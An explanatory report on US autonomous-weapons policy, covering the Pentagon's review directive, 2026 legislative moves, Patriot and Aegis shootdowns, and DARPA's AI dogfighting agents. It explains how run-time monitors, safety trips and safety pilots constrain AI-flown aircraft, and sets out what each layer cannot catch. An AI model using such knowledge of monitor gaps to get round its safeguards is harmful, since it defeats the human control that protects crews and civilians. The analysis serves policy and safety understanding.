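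If the Navy replaced the gun's written rules about speed and heading with an opaque neural network, the gun would remain exempt from senior review because its use would not have changed. The Navy would still have to test the new software and have people who could explain the technology, but none of the three senior officials would have to check that the Navy had done so before the system, which has only seconds to act, entered service.

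If the ship's captain wanted to use the gun against people on a pier, the gun would no longer be attacking equipment. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside its exemption, so the captain could not rely on the Navy's original reasoning alone.

### A drone that looks for tanks

If an operator draws a square on a map, ten kilometres on each side, and orders a drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside it, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive. The operator has chosen only a type of tank, and the drone chooses which individual tanks to attack. The directive's definition of a "specific target group" can include a particular formation of tanks, but not a particular model. Because the drone is attacking and not defending, it needs senior approval at both stages.

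The reviewers could examine what the drone would do if it found a wreck beside a school, a tank that friendly troops had captured, or a kind of tractor that was not in its network's training data. If they approved it for half-hour searches in an empty desert, using it in a town would probably need another approval, because the surroundings and the risk to civilians would be very different.

A small change in the order could remove the need for review. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The operator has selected a specific group, so the drones seem to be semi-autonomous. But the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

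The delay matters because a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the circle covers about 1,257 square kilometres. A larger circle makes the drones more likely to find tanks from another formation, or vehicles that are not tanks. For missiles that find their target after launch, the Pentagon requires tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. It does not specify how high that probability must be, so a force could stretch the rule to cover a very wide search.

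A 2012 Pentagon directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose new targets if it lost contact with its operators. The 2023 version omits this rule. Some of the protection remains, because a drone that its makers intend to choose targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs review. But this test depends on the makers' intent, whereas the old rule specified how the drone had to behave.

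### Software that recommends targets

Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, does not need senior review, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". An officer who accepts a recommendation has selected the target, so the guided missile that then destroys it counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review either.

If the software fired the missile at whatever target was at the top of the list, without an officer's approval, the combination would be an autonomous weapon. A single approval can therefore keep an otherwise similar process out of the senior review. The requirement of appropriate human judgment applies to the missile in both cases, but it does not specify how long the officer must look at a recommendation or what evidence the officer must see. An officer who accepts hundreds of recommendations a day, spending a few seconds on each,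 may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends an hour planning one autonomous attack.

The boundary is harder to draw when software plans and carries out several steps by itself. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyse data and also plan and test courses of action for commanders. It is unclear how the directive would classify such agents, especially if they control other software that assigns weapons to targets.

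### Criticism and the Pentagon's reasons

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for making it easier for the United States to develop and acquire autonomous weapons, and for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" as ambiguous as before. It also warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over any weapons it transferred abroad. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border forces.

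Pentagon leaders considered the original directive sound but due for some adjustments after a decade, and an official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense mostly found the changes helpful because the flow chart and the working group show program managers what they have to do. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, explains the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

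The critics are right that the phrase gives reviewers no fixed minimum. If two groups of officials reached opposite decisions about the same drone, nobody could tell from the definition which group was wrong. But a simple minimum would work badly. Requiring a person to approve every target, for example, would stop the ship's gun from working in automatic mode, when its crew need it most, and would change nothing about recommendation software, where a person already approves every target. The Pentagon could instead keep the general phrase and require officials who approve a weapon to record what its operator must know and how much time the operator will have to act on it.

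Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers all military AI, including software that is not a weapon, and calls for every system to be explainable and traceable. It also warns that protection of civilians could gradually weaken as armed forces accept limited human judgment and substitute probabilities for the qualitative judgments that international law requires. That danger is greatest for recommendation software, because a score of 0.93 may look like an answer to a legal question when it is only an estimate of what an object is. Explaining every shot would be impractical for the ship's gun, but its engineers could still explain the technology before anyone used it.

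### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, although the Pentagon may have changed its internal practice without publishing anything.

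On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He feared faster fielding, less time for testing, and limits on people's ability to exercise judgment. He doubted that anyone had analysed the dangers properly, because of the short deadline and the president's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

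Gallego was concerned about military power as well as civilian deaths. US forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly through their airspace. If an American weapon killed people in an allied country, its government might withdraw that permission. An enemy that manipulated a poorly tested system into attacking the wrong people could therefore benefit without destroying any American equipment. This gives a military its own reason to avoid harming civilians by mistake. In the earlier race model, a team would lose more if its own system failed, so it would choose a higher level of safety.

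He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public. The questions covered protection against friendly fire, enemy manipulation, the safety of civilians in host countries, and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. Some questions also concerned recommendation software, which the directive does not cover.

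### The Senate's proposal

On 10 June, two days before Gallego's letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* identifies the bill as S. 4784. The draft's rules on military AI closely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The Arms Control Association describes a compromise that largely supports lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would make several safeguards law.

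The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that people must be able to supervise a system and end its actions. The system must give them enough information to monitor it, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and keep records of the data and "logic" behind its selection of targets.

The requirement for records would make it easier to understand what happened after the event, but engineers would have to work out what counts as the logic of a neural network. Saving every calculation would give them an exact account that no officer could interpret. The picture, score and software version that investigators used in the lorry example would usually be more useful, but it is unclear whether they would count as "logic".

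The committee would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If ten crews each stop the same type of gun from firing at a friendly aircraft, each crew may treat the event as a local problem, but an engineer with all ten reports can look for a common cause.

Writing the review process into law could matter more than any of the new wording, because neither Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board nor a new version of the directive could then remove it. But the law would still depend on people to carry it out, and the draft gives an important part of the testing to the office of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

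The committee's strictest rule would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June.

None of this was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared a bill that the House had passed with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. Both chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the president, and they may drop or weaken the committee's AI rules in doing so.

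### The revised targeting doctrine

The directive deals with weapons, while the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine guides the staff who find targets and prepare attacks. Under the April 2026 version, AI could reportedly start some steps itself. The public information about that version comes from Bloomberg's June reporting on internal documents, which Amoussou summarises.

A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from different operations. The work must have begun well before Hegseth's January memorandum, even if it influenced the final version. The Pentagon had also started the Thunderforge project in March 2025 to combine intelligence and sensor data for military planning, with commanders keeping final authority over weapons.

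Whether the doctrine conflicts with the directive depends on which steps AI may start. If software detects a possible launcher and sends a drone to take more pictures, it has not selected a target for attack, and the directive does not apply. If the software assigns a missile to the launcher but an officer must still approve the launch, the missile remains semi-autonomous. If the missile will fire unless the officer objects in time, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. An attack on a launcher would not normally qualify for the defensive exemption, so that system would need senior review.

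The defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the tools in use now, but the doctrine is meant to guide the introduction of new ones. Without the doctrine's text, outsiders cannot tell whether officers will approve each attack or only watch for attacks they should stop.

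## Air defence with seconds to decide

Warships and missile batteries have had automatic modes since the 1980s, long before neural networks were widely used, because some attacks leave people almost no time to decide. The Pentagon exempts certain defensive weapons from senior review for the same reason. Simple geometry gives the time available to respond to a sea-skimming missile.

### The warning a ship gets

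The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. From a height h, a straight line of sight touches the sea at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With h in metres, the distance is then about 4.12√h km. The radar and the missile each have such a horizon, and the radar can detect the missile once the two meet:

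d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km.

For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 28 km. A missile flying just below the speed of sound (306 metres a second) covers that distance in 90 seconds, and one flying at two and a half times the speed of sound (850 metres a second) covers it in 33 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose they have to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second. The interceptor needs about 8 seconds to get there, so it must leave the ship while the faster missile is still 12 km away. If the radar also needs 5 seconds to establish a firm track, the time left for a decision is short:

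| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 90 s | 33 s |
| From horizon to latest launch | 66 s | 18 s |
| Left for a decision | 61 s | 13 s |

A written explanation that took 15 seconds to read would be useless against the faster missile, but an officer could read it and still have 46 seconds to act against the slower one. If several missiles arrived together, even those 46 seconds would soon run out.

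A force can gain some time by placing its radar higher. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres adds only 9 seconds against the faster missile. But an aircraft at 8,000 metres has a radar horizon of about 378 km for the same missile, which is more than seven minutes of flight. To detect the missile at that range, the aircraft's radar must be powerful enough and able to distinguish it from the waves.

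### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is the radar-guided gun that American warships use as a last defence. In automatic mode it follows written rules and needs no order for each shot, so the crew mainly decides when to switch that mode on, though they can also hold its fire. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, one of its two guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

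Aegis connects a ship's main radar to its computers, displays and longer-range missiles. Crews can give it rules for labelling aircraft and, in its most automatic setting, for launching missiles. On the Vincennes, people made the decisions. The officer coordinating air defence ordered the missile crew to take the target. The crew's supervisor asked for spoken confirmation and pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key.

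Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, whereas Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles, which are too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

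### The Tornado

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them.

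Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe). The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

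The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained operators fired when the Tornado was 25 km away. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

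The crew could have read a useful explanation in that minute. One line on the screen could have shown that the label depended partly on a missing IFF reply, and that the crew had not loaded one of the codes. This would have given them a reason to doubt the label, though a crew trained to trust the system might still have fired.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. As Hawley describes it, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In April, radar interference created a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them for firing. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and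 the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. This was more dangerous because the launchers were on standby, so an order to ready them was in effect an order to fire. A display showing what would happen when the launchers became ready would have been more useful than any explanation of how the computer classified tracks. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair and based on hindsight.

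### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same 30 days.

Patriot therefore shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Both figures can be true because real targets were so rare, as with the launchers among lorries.

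The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft, so it called for more operator control. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises, and to connect air-defence systems that could not reliably share what they detected. Fixing IFF and connecting the systems would give crews better information without requiring them to think faster.

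Immediately after the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles at it. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's firing when he wrote in 2017. By then the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and was teaching operators to question the computer's labels.

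### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim another sent books and equipment falling in the control room.

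Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes:

| | What the crew believed or reported | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the code that the control tower had assigned to the airliner |
| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising steadily, to about 13,500 feet |
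| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Route | Turning to attack | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre |

The IFF mistake probably began when an operator selected the airliner on the screen but left the IFF reader aimed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The reader did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it could have picked up a military plane on the ground. The altitude mistake was harder to explain. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who already expects an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit. One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched that of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit.

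The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the track, but the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out a question about the old number. His timeline shows an operator calling up track 4474 about two minutes before the shot, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. But several sailors also recalled seeing or reporting a descent themselves, so the renumbering may not account for everything.

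Checking the altitude would have taken a second or two. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show it, but the smaller readout on each console did. His air-warfare adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and trusted the reports. When one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was probably an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

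The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's wrong label, while the crew of the Vincennes misjudged Flight 655's altitude even though their computer had it right. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data, but this does not show that such decisions should be left to machines, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. If it had been set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and did not respond to warnings, it would have shot down Flight 655 too.

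### Correcting the account afterwards

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its airway, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. A courier had collected the Vincennes's tapes on 5 July, and analysts sent their first results three days later. Without the tapes, investigators would have had little from the Vincennes except the mistaken but largely consistent memories of frightened people.

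The tapes also led Fogarty to recommend an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF reader that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some practice targets fly like airliners. But the ship had recorded the aircraft's movements much better than the actions of the people deciding whether to shoot it down. Analysts could not extract data from the display system, so nobody could establish what Rogers and his closest advisers had done at their consoles.

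Investigators also have to be able to read the records. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months. One reason, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, was the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

### Written rules and a crew's understanding

All these systems followed rules that people had written, so engineers could in principle explain every label. The British investigators could therefore read Patriot's criteria, see why a descending jet met them and conclude that the criteria should have been tighter. If a neural network had made the mistake, the investigators would have had to experiment on it, as with the lorry on sand. It would have made little difference to the crew in the battery, who saw only a symbol.

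Readable rules help only people who have time to read them. Patriot's crew had one minute, but the Army had years before the invasion to understand the system and failed to do so. Someone could have narrowed the criteria to Iraqi weapons in that time. Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct it in software upgrades, and operators' training never covered it. He had warned of the dangers of the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

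### Would better training and displays have been enough?

Showing altitude on the large screens might have saved Flight 655, and a tactical director who was certain which mode the batteries were in would probably not have given the order that led to the F/A-18 being shot down. Hawley reports that the Army's own board judged Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

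The Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, even though a hurried deployment had made it miss two exercises for the Middle East. Its crew already had a correct altitude in front of them. Another number on another screen would have competed for the crew's attention, which is why Crowe also wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. Patriot's record since 2003 is also discouraging. By 2017 trainees practised incidents like those of the war, yet Hawley found that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made training much longer, and it moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

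Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then leave a person to notice when the machine is wrong. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls this a Catch-22. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. More practice can help crews perform better in that minute, but they also need a reason to expect errors and enough independent information to recognise them.

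*Machine Failing (2024)* attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns partly to failures in software development and procurement, which suggests that changes are needed well before any crew takes over. Hawley likewise complains that the Pentagon leaves most evaluation until a system is nearly complete, when redesign is expensive. If experienced operators had tried early versions of Patriot's controls in crowded airspace, engineers might have found that the automatic mode gave people too few chances to intervene.

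None of this would let an officer study a track in the 13 seconds the faster missile leaves. People have to decide before such an attack when to switch on the automatic mode, what it may shoot at and how to keep everyone else out of its way. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and Fogarty wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. Measures like these make mistakes less likely without using any of the crew's time.

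## AI fighter pilots

Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, a neural network that flies a fighter aircraft has no written rules, and it issues commands faster than a person can follow. DARPA put such networks into dogfights (close-range battles between fighters) to find out whether pilots could come to trust them.

### How the agents learned

Eight teams competed in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials with AI agents that flew simulated F-16s. The best agents used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error and does not require examples of correct manoeuvres. Many times a second, each agent's neural network receives numbers describing the two aircraft and sends out settings for the stick, rudder and throttle. A program scores the results and adjusts the network's weights to make commands that led to high scores more likely.

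*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin trained the agent that came second. The agent issued 50 commands a second. To damage its opponent, it had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away with its nose pointed at the opponent to within about one degree. At 3,000 feet, the zone where it could do damage was only about 100 feet wide. Damage per second at a distance of d feet was (3,000 − d)/2,500, or 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet.

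An untrained agent would almost never hit anything, so it would have no score to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent and pointing towards it, and penalties for flying too low. They trained one network to get behind the opponent and two to shoot from any direction, including head-on. Ten times a second, a fourth network chose which of the three would fly. The engineers could see which network was flying and knew what they had rewarded it for, but they didn't know why it banked left at a particular moment.

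The agent first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, the engineers added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of other teams' agents as opponents, and matched it more often with those it had trouble beating. An agent that practises against only one opponent may learn a trick that fails against others.

### Five wins to none

In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems, a newcomer to defence work, beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then faced a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written for the laboratory that ran the contest, reports that the agent won all five fights, mostly through very accurate head-on gun attacks at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the early merges only in the last fight. Lockheed's agent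 also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0.

The contest's conditions favored the AI agents. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information", meaning they received the other aircraft's exact position, speed and remaining health without the errors of a real sensor. Pointing the aircraft's nose at the opponent counted as shooting, so the agents did not need a working gun. Nobody could die in a head-on collision. There was only one other aircraft, always an enemy, so the agents never had to choose a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that DARPA's early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke.

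Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, drew on DARPA's work when he told a conference in December 2023, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). He thought people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. Kendall put the best pilot's reaction time at a few tenths of a second and the AI's at a microsecond. Lockheed's agent issued a command every 20,000 microseconds, which is still about ten times faster than a pilot. But the agents in the 2020 contest also had perfect information, and the results don't show how much of their success came from speed.

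### The X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program moved the agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. They first flew it in December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024). Engineers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air (Aerospace America).

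In September 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. That was probably the closing speed, which would have put the aircraft 1.1 seconds from a collision. Officials kept the results secret.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are not many. If pilots needed to take over on one flight in ten, there would still be about an 11% chance of 21 flights without a takeover. The agents also changed so often that the flights tested many versions of the software.

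### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA wanted a pilot to manage the wider battle while the AI flew, which is possible only if the pilot does not watch the AI constantly. To study this, test pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes cockpit sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses for signs of whether they trusted the AI.

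In a later experiment partly funded by DARPA, Smith and Schnell tracked pilots' eye and head movements during real combat manoeuvres (*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, 2026). The pilots did other combat tasks while an AI appeared to be flying. When the researchers added a system to guide the pilots' attention, the pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the AI more.

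More trust is good only if the AI is reliable. A pilot may seem just as relaxed looking away from a faulty agent as from a reliable one, so researchers also need to plant faults, as in DARPA's StarCraft experiment, and see whether pilots notice.

### Limits in place of explanations

In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, said there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) linked this to the difficulty of seeing how a machine reasons. Testing alone cannot solve this problem. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that proving such a system safe by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours.

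Engineers limit what the network can do. The X-62A keeps experiments within a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than an F-16 can fly. If an agent crosses certain boundaries, safety trips switch it off and restore the normal controls, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

Another safeguard is a run-time monitor, separate software between the agent and the controls. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system is an example. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if that path hits the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up, regardless of why the pilot or agent was diving.

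A newer monitor, called Guardrails, takes control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft started a safe backup manoeuvre now. Let h be the smallest margin by which the aircraft would stay inside its limits. The monitor then sends the controls a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's or agent's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

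The constant β sets how early the monitor steps in. With β = 1, the backup's share of the command is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% when no margin is left. If the agent pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g and the backup commands 3 g, the combined command at a margin of 1 is about 1.4 g, and the aircraft starts to level out.

The Air Force tested the Guardrails monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and an invisible wall, and failed each time. The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. These flights did not test the monitor with an AI in control or with another aircraft to avoid. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers both, but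 only in simulation.

Such limits can make development faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team fly an agent, retrain it on the flight data and fly it again within hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) argues that monitors in general can speed development, because methods of verifying new kinds of control software often arrive years or decades after the software.

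### One pass, layer by layer

Suppose an AI-flown fighter meets another aircraft head-on, with the two closing at 1,200 miles an hour. The other aircraft is friendly, but no one knows this. Engineers have limited the fighter to 7 g and set its monitor to keep it at least 500 feet from other aircraft and above 5,000 feet. The AI agent flies straight at the other aircraft to shoot, commands a 10 g turn, then rolls over and dives to come around again.

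| Layer | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and flight tests | Bad habits that appeared in practice fights | Behaviour in situations that nobody tried |
| Limits on commands | The 10 g turn, which becomes 7 g | A gentle turn towards the wrong aircraft |
| Independent monitor | The collision course and the dive | Dangers missing from its sensors or maps, and the wrong target |
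| Safety pilot | Trouble that develops over several seconds | Anything that is over in about a second |
| Recorded data | The cause of a mistake, after landing | The mistake itself |

The monitor has to act early to prevent a head-on collision. If the fighter began a 7 g pull-up when the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart, it would rise only about 125 feet off its original path before they met. To miss by 500 feet, it would have to start 2.3 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were still 4,000 feet apart. The guns in the AlphaDogfight contest worked only within 3,000 feet, so the monitor would break off a straight head-on attack before the agent could fire. This precaution would reduce the agent's performance by ruling out a tactic that worked very well for Heron's agent.

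None of the layers reacts to the friendly aircraft, because the limits and the monitor check only how the fighter moves, and it can fly correctly while attacking a friend. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA's team also trained and tested the agents to obey combat training rules, stay within weapons engagement zones and keep a clear line of fire. These rules would prevent a shot through a third aircraft, but they would not help if the target itself was mislabeled, as the Tornado was on Patriot's screen.

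Engineers investigating the attack afterwards, as in the lorry case, would need the right hardware as well as the recorded data. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different chips. The differences were around one part in a million, but at 50 commands a second they could add up and turn a win into a loss. An investigator who replayed a shootdown on an office computer might therefore see the aircraft behave differently. Rounding the numbers reduced the problem.

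### Uncrewed escorts and the decision to fire

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a standard Air Force F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot aboard change between human and AI control with a switch. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab had already let Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E in trials of long-range combat. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so.

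The US Air Force is also testing uncrewed escorts, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. One fired a real air-to-air missile for the first time in July 2026, according to *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026). In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the escorts would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. In October, an F-22 directed an escort in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported a missile launch from another escort's internal weapons bay.

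That last missile was aimed at a digital target, so the test covered the launch but not whether the escort could tell friend from enemy. The test also did not establish who would authorise a shot in combat. An escort that selected targets by itself would normally need senior review under the Pentagon's directive.

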